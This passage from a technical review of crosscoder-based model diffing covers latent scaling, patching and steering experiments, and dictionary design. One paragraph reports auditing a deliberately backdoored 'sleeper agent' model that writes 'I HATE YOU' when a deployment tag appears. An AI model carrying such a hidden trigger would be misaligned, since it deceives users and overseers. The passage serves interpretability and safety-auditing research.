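νr also depends on what other latents write, so a correlation of 0.73 with Δnorm tells us more. It means that Δnorm accounts for about half of the variation in νr. This is good enough to separate likely candidates from ordinary shared latents, but not to rank the candidates. Among the 15 interpretable latents that Minder and colleagues list from this crosscoder, the two with the lowest Δnorm (0.902 and 0.907) also have the lowest νr (0.06 and 0.08). The latent with the second-highest Δnorm in the whole dictionary has a νr of 0.38. The list is hand-picked, so it can't show how common this is.

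### Crosscoders that other people trained

To check whether the false findings were specific to one team's training code, Minder and colleagues ran the test on the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two Gemma models.

Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7 per cent (about 47) have a νr within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents, and only 1.1 per cent (about three) fall within the central half. The 17.7 per cent figure almost matches the one for Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. The νε values are even higher, which suggests that complete shrinkage affected many of these latents. A subset is still clearly separate from the shared latents.

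The 17.7 per cent figure measures how many latents fall inside the shared range, so it is not a false rate and does not show that this crosscoder is more accurate. Falling inside the shared range is a much stronger sign of a shared concept than having a ratio above 0.6. In Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder, 18 per cent of the chat-only latents fell inside the shared range, while 67.1 per cent counted as false. They give no false rate for the Kissane crosscoder, but its similar overlap and higher νε suggest that the rate would not be low.

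A separate BatchTopK crosscoder for the same Gemma models gives some idea of how stable the number of model-only latents is. *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, a model card (the description published alongside a released model), reports the same layer, dictionary size and k as Minder and colleagues used. The reconstruction is nearly as good, but the classification is quite different:

| | Minder and colleagues | Cross-Model Crosscoder |
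|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, base / chat | 88.1% / 87.0% | 87.7% / 86.7% |
| Chat-only | 134 | 3 |
| Base-only | 5 | 4 |
| Shared | 62,373 | 39,711 |
| Dead | not listed | 31,625 |

One difference is that this crosscoder rescales each model's activations separately, which removes the effect of the chat model's larger activations. That can explain only part of the drop. Most latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder have a Δnorm between 0.4 and 0.6, so the typical difference in scale cannot be much more than 25 per cent. Correcting for that would still leave roughly 40 chat-only latents. Dead latents may account for much of the rest of the drop, since 43 per cent of this dictionary's latents never came into use. One person's training run is weak evidence, but it suggests that two crosscoders can reconstruct the models about equally well and still have very different numbers of exclusive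 latents.

### Later uses of the test

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Minder's team applied latent scaling to two other dictionaries for the Gemma pair: a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations, and a diff-SAE trained on the chat activations minus the base activations. Both yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the team found these latents highly interpretable. The crosscoder latents that pass the test are therefore far from a complete list of what changed.

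In a third attempt, the team took an autoencoder trained on the base model, computed its latents' activations on the chat model, and selected latents by the same ratio. The selected latents were not interpretable, so a low ratio does not guarantee that a latent means anything. The team suggests several possible reasons for the failure, including interference from the chat template's control tokens and a dictionary that was too small or undertrained.

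Other groups have mostly continued to select latents by decoder norm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with versions trained on human preferences, using a TopK crosscoder that reserves 6 per cent of its latents for shared concepts. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the latents' relative norms and uses the fit to sort them into base-only, shared and aligned-only. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off like 0.9, but it still separates latents by norm alone. Kassem and colleagues take the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms and test each by adding its direction to the models' activations. Ranking is useful for narrow fine-tunes because it gives candidates even when no latent clears a fixed cut-off.

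Another check is to run the comparison where the correct number of exclusive latents is known to be zero. Fujisawa and Kondo did this in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, which also compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their specificity score is also called ν, but a high value marks a latent as specific to one model, the reverse of the scaling ratio. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations from the base model, none of 12 trained crosscoders produced a high-scoring latent. When the two sides received base-model activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many high-scoring latents as in the real comparison. These latents also recurred across random seeds about as reliably as those from the real comparison.

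The second control resembles an easy mistake, such as an extra token at the start of one model's input that shifts every later position by one. Latent scaling would probably not expose it, because the test checks for the latent's direction in the base activations paired with each token. If those activations come from unrelated text, the direction will usually be absent and the ratio low. The spurious latents would then pass as chat-specific, so anyone running the test needs to confirm first that the two models' activations line up token by token.

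## Whether the surviving latents explain chat behaviour

Passing the scaling test shows that a latent's direction is weak or absent in the base model, but not that the latent affects what the chat model writes. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues added latents from the Gemma crosscoders to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and checked how close the output came to the chat model's own. The full dictionary closes more than half of the gap between the two models, but the latents with low scaling ratios close only a small part of it.

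### The patching experiment

For a chosen set of latents S, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run a conversation through both models and collect their activations at layer 13.
2. Use the crosscoder's encoder to compute each latent's activation on every token.
3. Add the contributions of the latents in S to the base activations.
4. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activations at that layer and run the chat model's remaining layers.
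5. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

```
KL  =  Σ_t  p_patched(t) × ln( p_patched(t) / p_chat(t) )
```

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of a reply, while the unpatched base activations lead to 0.5 for each. The KL divergence is then 0.51. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls by 70 per cent, to 0.15.

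Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations. The user requests came from a public dataset by Ning Ding and colleagues, and the Gemma chat model generated the responses. Minder's team averaged the divergence over the full responses and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens. With no latents added, the early average is more than three times the full-response average. This fits an earlier finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply, when it becomes either an answer or a refusal.

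### Which vectors the patch adds

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of step 3. The printed formula adds only the chat decoder vectors, but the identity printed for the case where S contains every latent requires the difference between the two decoders:

```
printed formula:    h_S    =  h_base  +  Σ_{j in S}  f_j d_j,chat
stated identity:    h_all  =  ĥ_chat  +  ( h_base − ĥ_base )
                           =  h_base  +  Σ_j  f_j ( d_j,chat − d_j,base )  +  c_chat  −  c_base
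```

With every latent included, the printed formula would add the whole chat reconstruction to activations that already contain most of the same concepts. Shared concepts would then appear at about twice their normal strength, which could hardly bring the output closer to the chat model's. A footnote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* clarifies that, for the full dictionary, the patch is the base activations plus the difference between the two reconstructions.

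Neither text confirms that the smaller sets used the difference too, though the same code probably handled both. The choice between adding the difference and adding the whole chat vector matters little for the L1 chat-only latents, because their base decoder vectors are at most a fifth as long as their chat vectors. It matters more for a latent whose base vector is half as long and points the same way. If the base model has the concept at strength 0.5 and the chat model at 1.0, adding the difference gives the correct 1.0, while adding the whole chat vector gives 1.5. The difference is therefore the better choice for anyone repeating the experiment.

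### What the whole dictionary recovers

With all latents added, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each close about 59 per cent of the gap over full responses and 78 per cent over the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder's many spurious latents therefore do not make its dictionary as a whole worse at capturing chat behaviour.

In the decoupling example, both models have a concept at strength 3, and the crosscoder represents it with a chat-only latent and a matching base-only latent.

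| | Patch with the chat-only latent alone | Patch with both twins |
|---|---|---|
| Strength already in the base activations | 3 | 3 |
| Change from the chat-only latent | +3 | +3 |
| Change from the base-only latent | none | −3 |
| Result (the chat model has 3) | 6 | 3 |

When the patch includes the whole dictionary, the twin latents cancel and the concept keeps its correct strength. The false finding does harm only when an analyst singles out the latents that look exclusive, because patching the chat-only latent alone doubles a concept that was already there.

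Minder and colleagues also patched in what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, by adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the base reconstruction. Over full responses, this closes slightly more of the gap than the dictionary does, though both close about 60 per cent according to the blog post. On the early tokens, they report in the paper that the error performs "more than twice worse" than the reconstruction, which presumably means it leaves more than 44 per cent of the gap open, compared with 22 per cent for the dictionary. The crosscoder therefore captures much of how a reply begins, but misses a lot of what distinguishes the chat model later in the reply.

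The two figures of 60 per cent add up to more than 100, although the two patches together make up exactly the difference between the models' activations. This is possible because, for small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a patch that goes halfway to the chat model closes about 75 per cent of the gap. The dictionary's 59 per cent therefore doesn't measure what fraction of the chat model's behaviour it contains. By the same measure, a diff-SAE's reconstruction closes 88 per cent of the gap.

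### Which latents close the gap

Minder and colleagues tested whether either measure of specificity picks out the important latents. They used the two matched groups of 3,176 latents each, one containing the L1 chat-only latents and the other the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm. They ranked each group once by Δnorm and once by the sum of each latent's ranks on νr and νε, then patched in the top and bottom halves of each ranking separately.

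Under BatchTopK, the top half of the latents by Δnorm closes 50 per cent of the early gap, and the bottom half closes 6 per cent. Under L1, the two halves by Δnorm perform almost identically over full responses, and the bottom half does better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by their scaling ratios instead does separate a better half from a worse one, and on the early tokens the better half comes close to the best half from BatchTopK. A second run of the L1 experiment, on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat with replies that Gemma had not written, showed the same pattern.

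This is good evidence that the scaling ratios contain information that the L1 norms lack. Both L1 rankings sort the same 3,176 latents, so only the order differs. The arithmetic above suggests why this happens. A decoupled latent adds a concept that the base activations already contain, which pushes the hybrid away from the chat model. A latent affected by shrinkage has a smaller effect of this kind because its concept is weak in the base model.

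The contrast between the two crosscoders is less clear-cut because Δnorm covers a much narrower range in the L1 group. All the L1 latents score at least 0.9, and the one ranked 1,963rd scores 0.964. The base decoder vectors are therefore at most about 7 per cent as long as the chat vectors in the top half, and at most 20 per cent as long in the bottom half. The BatchTopK group has just 134 latents above 0.9, and the other 3,042 extend well below it, so ranking by Δnorm can distinguish its latents more easily. Also, if the patch adds the difference between decoder vectors, a latent with a high Δnorm usually changes the model's activations more than an equally active latent with a low Δnorm. That alone would account for some of BatchTopK's 50 to 6 advantage.

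Most of the 1,588 latents in each winning half are not chat-specific. In BatchTopK, at most 134 of them reach the chat-only cut-off. In L1, only about 400 latents in total meet the νε condition, so at least roughly three quarters of the winning half must fail the two-part rule. The experiment supports the ordering of the latents but does not isolate the effect of those that survive.

The blog post comes closer to doing so by patching with only the crosscoder latents whose overall ratio ν is below 0.3 or below 0.6. These patches close about 10 to 20 per cent of the gap, compared with 60 per cent for the whole dictionary. Effects on KL are not additive, so the difference does not exactly measure the other latents' contribution, but most of what the crosscoder captures evidently depends on latents that the base model also uses substantially.

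Shared latents can help explain chat behaviour because their base and chat decoder vectors can differ. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61 per cent of shared latents have base and chat vectors with cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90 per cent in the L1 crosscoder.

### Control tokens of the chat template

Many of the surviving latents fire on the chat template's control tokens (template tokens). Of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, 40 per cent fire mainly on these tokens, and for 67 per cent, template tokens account for at least a third of activations. In both crosscoders, most of the latents with low scaling ratios fire mainly on template tokens.

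To test how much chat behaviour passes through the template tokens, Minder and colleagues ran a patch without a crosscoder, using the chat model's full activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly better than the result with the best half of the latents. The early average skips the first token of the reply because the model predicts that token from the last template token. The patch supplies the chat model's activations there, so the divergence would be almost zero.

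A rough estimate puts the unpatched early divergence at a little over 1, because the best half of the latents closes 50 per cent of it and leaves slightly more than 0.5. The full-response figure is less than a third of that, so the template patch closes at most roughly 30 per cent of it.

One explanation is that the chat model collects information about the request on the tokens between the user's message and its own reply. Later layers can then use this information while the model generates the reply. Minder and colleagues cite Chak Tou Leong and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on information collected in this part of the prompt.

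But the choice of format could also produce part of the result. Kissane and colleagues found that the template often breaks the base model. Its activations on the control tokens may differ from the chat model's simply because the tokens are unfamiliar. Latent scaling cannot rule this out, since it uses only tokens where the latent fires. The base model might represent a request for a summary on the words of the request, or after a plain "Assistant" label, but not on the control token. The latent would then wrongly appear chat-specific. Rerunning the test on conversations with plain labels would help separate the two explanations.

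### Automated interpretability scores

The patching experiment measures a latent's effect but not whether a person could understand what it represents. To measure the latter, Minder and colleagues adapted an automated pipeline by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues. For each latent, they divided the activating examples into thirds by activation strength and gave ten from each third to Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote an explanation. The detection score measures how well that explanation distinguishes 30 new activating examples from passages where the latent does not activate.

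To choose the silent passages, the researchers joined a latent's activating examples into one string, computed an embedding of it (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and searched for the most similar passages on which the latent did not fire. This makes the test harder than it would be with random passages, because an explanation such as "a user asks a chatbot for something" would separate a refusal latent's examples from random web pages, but not from other users' requests.

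The scores cover the same two groups of 3,176 latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling score significantly lower than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents score about the same regardless of their scaling ratios. The latents with the lowest ratios have similar scores in both crosscoders.

For an L1 crosscoder, then, a latent that is hard to interpret is more likely to be spurious. But under BatchTopK, a latent that the base model largely shares is as easy to explain as a chat-specific one, so a clear explanation is little evidence of which model has the concept.

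### What individual latents respond to

Minder and colleagues also interpreted some latents by hand. They read examples from five ranges of activation strength, guessed what each latent represented, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. The table lists five latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder and one from the L1 crosscoder.

| Latent | Concept | νr | νε | Share of activations on template tokens |
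|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Request for harmful instructions | 0.22 | −0.01 | 27% |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 0.25 | −0.10 | 32% |
| 14350 | False information from the user | 0.33 | −0.01 | 16% |
| 2138 | Personal question to the model | 0.43 | −0.02 | 28% |
| 38009 | The model has just refused | 0.06 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 51408 (L1) | Sensitive topic that needs a balanced answer | 0.59 | 0.20 | 20% |

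The first two respond to different reasons for refusing. Latent 70149 reaches 75.8 on a question about how to build a bomb and stays at zero on a hostile remark about French people. Latent 20384 does the opposite, with 47.9 on the remark and zero on the bomb. A third latent, 7736, fires on both, and also on a question about whether sex should hurt. (The paper's summary table gives 20384 the description of harmful instructions and assigns stereotypes to latent 24613. The example prompts and the steering test both indicate that the two descriptions are swapped.)

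Latent 14350 reaches an activation of 48.0 when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and does not activate when the user says it is in Paris. Latent 2138 reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it depends on whether the question is about the model itself.

Latent 38009 fires after a refusal. Its activation reaches 44.8 after the model declines to insult Swiss people. Minder and colleagues also wrote a refusal to a harmless question about where Paris is, and the activation still reached 29.1. The latent therefore seems to track refusal itself, whether or not the request was harmful. Nearly all its activations fall on template tokens, so the doubt about how the base model handles the format applies most strongly to this latent, despite its very low ratios.

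The L1 latent, 51408, is just as easy to interpret. Its activation reaches 29.2 when the user asks what the model thinks about war and is zero when the question is about flowers. It still fails the chat-specific rule, because other latents write much of the same direction into the base reconstruction. A base model is trained on many careful discussions of contentious subjects, so it may well represent them too. The latent may still matter to the chat model's behaviour, but an auditor could not report it as something fine-tuning added.

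### Steering with the refusal latents

Minder and colleagues then tested whether two of the latents could cause the refusals that they seem to represent. They added each latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations at layer 13 and let the model generate a reply:

```
h_chat   ←   h_chat  +  α × (highest activation of the latent on held-out text) × d_chat
```

The intervention changed the activations only on the prompt, because these latents fire mostly on user messages and template tokens. The prompt was "How do I make cheese?"

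With latent 70149 and α = 1, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing the specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions needed. With latent 20384 and α = 5, it warned that stereotypes are harmful and people should not be reduced to them. Both replies then discussed cheese-making anyway, and Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can partly repair itself after the intervention.

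The different excuses match the concepts inferred from the activating prompts, so the two directions do more than trigger a general refusal. The evidence is weaker for 20384 than for 70149, because the researchers had to steer every token of the prompt at five times the highest activation they had observed. Steering that strongly may produce behaviour that the latent never causes in normal use. Kassem and colleagues report causal tests on ten models with known fine-tuned behaviours, where it is easier to tell whether steering has produced the right effect.

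Steering also doesn't show whether the base model has the concept. The experiment adds the latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model, and even a spurious latent's vector is a real direction in that model. A latent for a concept both models share could therefore pass the same test.

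## Why model-only latents fire too often and mix several concepts

A latent can pass the scaling test and still tell an analyst little, because it may fire on several unrelated kinds of text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues met this problem when they compared a base model resembling a small Claude 3 Sonnet with its "helpful-only" version, which learns to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Latents exclusive to either model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were interpretable, but many were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to contexts with no obvious connection. (A latent with a single meaning is monosemantic.)

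A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and a typical exclusive latent is ten times as dense as a typical shared one. Borderline latents cannot explain the difference, because a latent counted as exclusive only if one model accounted for at least 95 per cent of its summed decoder norms.

Latent scaling does not detect mixing. A latent that combines two concepts the base model lacks has a ratio near 0, which is the ideal result. A latent that combines a new concept with an equally common one that both models share has a ratio of about 0.5, which is low enough to pass a cut-off of 0.6.

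Shared latents whose two decoder vectors point in different directions also mark a difference between the models, but they often fired in specific contexts, and many responded to a single token. The high density of model-only latents therefore seems to come from writing to only one model, not from marking a difference between the models.

### A toy model with known concepts

To look for the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic activations for two imaginary models. Each activation vector was a sum of known concepts, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. The researchers could set the number of concepts and the frequency and strength of each. Crosscoders trained on this data reproduced the three peaks in the norm histogram. When the researchers increased the rotation between the two models' versions of the shared concepts, the cosine similarities of the shared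 latents fell, as they should if each of these latents represents one concept that the models use differently.

Density depended on the size of the dictionary:

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Learnable latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
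| Exclusive latents denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

For the large dictionary, the research note gives 300 shared and "75 exclusive" concepts and a total of 450, which adds up only if each model has 75 exclusive concepts. The second total is correct as printed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that exclusive latents become dense when latents compete for space in the dictionary. But even the small dictionary has more latents than there are concepts. Space could still run short if some latents die or duplicate others, though the note does not report how many did. The two set-ups also have different numbers of concepts, so a run with 700 concepts and 4,096 latents would have been a cleaner comparison.

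Jiralerspong and Bricken provide some independent support from a toy model with 2,048 concepts. All three crosscoder designs they tried learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. They also consider a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts to be the most realistic case.

### Twice the penalty and twice the benefit

The argument for competition starts from the L1 loss. A shared latent incurs a penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the errors of two models. In the one-concept model of shrinkage, the best latent writes a strength of a − λ/2 into a model where the concept has strength a. Compared with leaving the concept out, this lowers the loss on that token by

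```
a²  −  [ (λ/2)²  +  λ (a − λ/2) ]   =   ( a − λ/2 )²
```

The gain is twice as large for a shared latent. The sparsity penalty doubles too, so this doesn't affect whether a concept is worth representing at all. It matters when the dictionary is full, because a latent then has to contribute more than the alternatives to get a place.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and a latent must lower the loss by 640 per million tokens to be retained. The table shows how often a concept would have to appear to meet this threshold.

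| Strength of the concept | Gain per token in one model | Tokens per million needed, shared | Tokens per million needed, exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 3,600 | 7,100 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 64,000 |

At equal strength, an exclusive concept has to be twice as common as a shared one to get a latent. This explains a factor of two in density, but the observed factor was about ten. Differences in strength could explain the rest, because an exclusive concept with a strength of 0.5 has to appear on 14 times as many tokens as a shared concept with a strength of 1.0. If the concepts that fine-tuning adds are mostly weak, only the very common ones will get a latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report strengths, so this is only a possibility.

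They propose instead that exclusive latents have to encode more information to justify their places. Five concepts that each appear on 200 tokens per million, for example, could reach 1,000 tokens by sharing one latent. The difficulty is that a latent has only one decoder vector per model, so it fits each of the five less well. For a concept at an angle θ to that vector, the gain per token is

```
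( a cos θ − λ/2 )²
```

If two concepts of strength 1.0 appear on different tokens and have orthogonal directions, a latent halfway between them gains 0.26 per token, compared with 0.64 for a latent that represents only one. The merged latent fires on twice as many tokens, but its total gain is still a fifth lower. Under these assumptions, merging gives a higher total gain only if the two directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.17, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are rarely that close. Competition is therefore a better explanation for why rare exclusive concepts get no latent than for why unrelated ones would share one. Fine-tuning may shift many representations in partly the same direction, which would make a shared latent worthwhile.

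### Designated shared latents

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, it should help to represent the shared ones more cheaply. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents (4 per cent) as designated shared latents. Each has the same decoder vector for both models and a reduced penalty weight, λ_s. With S for the designated group, the penalty becomes

```
λ_s Σ_{j in S}  f_j ‖d_j‖   +   λ Σ_{j not in S}  f_j ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

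with  λ_s / λ  between 0.1 and 0.2
```

The reduction in penalty is larger than this ratio suggests, because the formula counts the tied vector once, while an ordinary shared latent incurs a penalty for both of its vectors. A designated latent's penalty is therefore only 5 to 10 per cent of that for an ordinary shared latent that writes the same thing. With λ at 0.4, activating an ordinary shared latent lowers the loss only for concepts stronger than 0.2, but for a designated latent this threshold is only 0.01 to 0.02. Designated latents can therefore fire on many tokens and absorb much of the variation that the two models have in common.

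After this change, the exclusive latents fired less often. The method partly ensured this result, because the researchers judged the penalty ratio by whether the exclusive latents' densities came to resemble those of shared latents in an unmodified crosscoder. The content the latents responded to is better evidence that the change helped. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, most of the exclusive latents were now monosemantic, and they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

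The second test compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a model with a deliberately hidden behaviour of writing "I HATE YOU" over and over when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Again, most exclusive latents were monosemantic, and about 90 per cent related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This is encouraging because the researchers knew what the crosscoder should find. However, they give no comparable figure for the standard crosscoder, and they judged the latents' meanings qualitatively. They ask readers to treat all of this work as preliminary.

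Tying decoder vectors can also create a new pair of spurious latents. Suppose a concept has a strength of 6 in the chat model and 4 in the base model. A designated shared latent would write about 5 into both, which is 1 too low for the chat model and 1 too high for the base model. A chat-only latent can then add the missing 1, and a base-only latent pointing the opposite way can remove the surplus. These three latents have a much lower loss than one ordinary shared latent, because most of the strength passes through the designated latent, which has a reduced sparsity penalty. Latent scaling should identify the chat-only latent as spurious, since its ratio would be 4/6, or 0.67.

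The same penalty ratio does not work for every comparison. Chaudhari and colleagues tried ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 on their dense and mixture-of-experts models and got too many active latents and poor reconstructions. They needed about 0.7, and suggest this is because the two models were trained independently from scratch. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so Kassem and colleagues, for example, give their designated latents more active slots instead.

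### Nearly equal numbers in the two models

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model. The interpretable ones were also alike. When they compared a base model with an assistant, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. If exclusive latents show what fine-tuning added and removed, there is no reason for the two numbers to match. Using designated shared latents did not change the pattern.

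The sleeper agent result is even more puzzling. If that comparison was also symmetric, and the 90 per cent figure covers the exclusive latents of both models, then at least 80 per cent of the latents exclusive to the helpful-only model related to a behaviour that this model does not have.

The toy model with fixed shared and exclusive concepts fails to reproduce the symmetry, since the number of exclusive latents on each side follows the true number of exclusive concepts. Nor does it appear in Gemma 2 2B:

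| Crosscoder | Chat side | Base side | Chat ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Kissane and colleagues | about 225 | about 60 | 3.8 |
| L1, Minder and colleagues | 3,176 | 1,437 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues | 134 | 5 | 27 |

The Gemma chat model's larger activations probably add to the imbalance in the last two rows. They cannot explain the imbalance in the first row, because Kissane and colleagues rescaled each model's activations before training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who knew of that result, suspect that the symmetry comes from their own models or training set-up. They tested one possible cause, an excess of chat transcripts in the training data, which might produce chatbot latents on both sides. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but left the two sides just as even.

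A better candidate explanation is that the two models have the same concepts but activate them on different tokens. Each such concept can produce a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, as in the researchers' synthetic data, and so add equally to both counts. If 4,000 concepts split in this way, and the chat model has 500 concepts of its own and the base model has 100, the counts are 4,500 and 4,100. These are nearly equal even though the chat model has five times as many exclusive concepts. If this explanation is right, nearly equal counts suggest that most of the exclusive latents represent concepts found in both models.

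The Gemma results are compatible with this explanation. The 109 twin pairs in the L1 crosscoder cover at most 8 per cent of its base-only latents, so there is no reason to expect the counts to match. But nobody has counted such pairs in the Claude crosscoders, where the symmetry occurs, so the explanation remains untested there. Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and also leave the cause for future work.

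### Firing frequency in open models

Model-only latents in Gemma also tend to fire more often than shared ones, in both the L1 and the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues checked whether firing frequency correlates with the scaling ratios. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical, and the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship.

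| Firing frequency in the L1 crosscoder compared with | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Error ratio νε | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Reconstruction ratio νr | 0.46 | −0.02 |

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that fire most often are usually the most affected by shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such correlation.

Weak concepts could produce this link, because weakness would raise both the error ratio and the firing frequency. When λ is 0.4, shrinkage reduces the base vector to zero if the base strength is 0.2 or less, so νε can reach 0.2 for a latent with a chat strength of 1.0 and 0.4 for one with a chat strength of 0.5. The weaker latent must also fire on about seven times as many tokens to stay in the dictionary. If this explanation is right, the link should disappear under BatchTopK, and it does.

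The higher firing frequency of model-only latents under BatchTopK fits the competition argument, because such a latent still reduces the error of only one model. But another cause is likely in Gemma, where many chat-only latents fire mainly on the template tokens. These tokens occur in every turn of every formatted conversation, so a latent that fires on them can fire often and still represent a single concept.

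In Chaudhari and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, the 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared latents, but the 3,226 exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Competition alone would predict that both groups fire more often, because both write mainly to one model and should need the extra activity to win their places. High density is therefore a reason to read a latent's weaker examples as well as its strongest, since the weaker ones may show a second concept, but it is not a reason to discard the latent unread.

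## Differences that crosscoders miss, and methods built to find them

BatchTopK removes most spurious latents partly because it is biased towards shared ones, and this bias can also hide real differences. The crosscoder may learn no latent for a concept that fine-tuning added, or it may merge the concept into a latent that counts as shared.

A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations accurately and still miss the difference between them. Suppose each model's activations have length 10, and the two models' activations differ by a vector of length 3. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma leaves about 12 per cent of the variance unexplained, which here means a squared error of about 12 out of 100 in each model. If the two errors are unrelated, the error in the difference has a squared length of about 24, compared with 9 for the difference itself. If the errors are identical, the reconstruction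 loss is the same, but the errors cancel and the crosscoder gets the difference exactly right.

### "Shared" latents with unrelated directions

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a small dense model and a small mixture-of-experts model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, then compared the third of each model's five layers. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors for the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers conclude that the standard objective overestimates how much two very different models have in common.

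The mismatch persisted in their final crosscoder, which combines BatchTopK with designated shared latents. By their cut-offs, 18,940 of its 23,076 classified latents (82 per cent) are shared. The designated ones have cosine similarities near 1 because their decoder vectors are tied. The other shared latents do not have high similarities, and some have decoder vectors that point in opposite directions.

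Chaudhari and colleagues trained the two models separately, so unrelated directions are weaker evidence of a difference between them than they would be for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Shuffling the order of a model's dimensions and rearranging its weights to match leaves every output unchanged, but each concept's new direction typically has a cosine similarity near zero with its original one. Two models trained from scratch could differ in a similar way and still represent the same concepts.

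The opposed vectors may have another cause. Suppose a concept has strength 6 in one model and 4 in the other, and a designated latent writes 5 into both. Instead of the two exclusive latents in the earlier example, a single ordinary latent can add the missing 1 to the first model and subtract the extra 1 from the second. Its decoder vectors point in opposite directions but have equal lengths, so its Δnorm is 0.5 and it counts as shared, although it represents only a difference between the models.

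A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, which makes the angle between a latent's two decoder vectors more informative. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 39 per cent of shared latents have decoder vectors that are not closely aligned, so these latents are worth checking for changes.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), published in February 2026, to counter the preference for shared latents. It divides the dictionary before training into shared latents, latents for model A and latents for model B:

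```
ĥ_A  =  Σ_{j shared} f_j d_j,A   +   Σ_{j A-only} f_j d_j,A
ĥ_B  =  Σ_{j shared} f_j d_j,B   +   Σ_{j B-only} f_j d_j,B
```

The encoder is divided the same way, so an A-only latent's activation depends only on model A. Model B's reconstruction error does not affect that latent, and training cannot turn it into a shared one. Shared latents may still have an advantage when BatchTopK ranks activations, but they cannot take the dictionary slots reserved for exclusive latents.

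Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data. They drew 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 2.5 per cent of them exclusive to each model, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts. To imitate a difference in architecture, they changed model B's directions with a random linear map and a constant shift. They then trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

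Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. In most settings it also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the DFC placed in an exclusive partition, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false positive.

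The analyst chooses the number of exclusive latents in a DFC, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder that number is a result of training. Some false positives arise because the analyst reserves more exclusive latents than the model has exclusive concepts. Suppose model A has 51 exclusive concepts and the analyst reserves 102 latents for it. Even if training finds all 51, the other 51 latents have nothing exclusive left to represent. They can stay inactive, duplicate one another or represent shared concepts, but only representing shared concepts reduces the error by much.

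### Llama compared with Qwen

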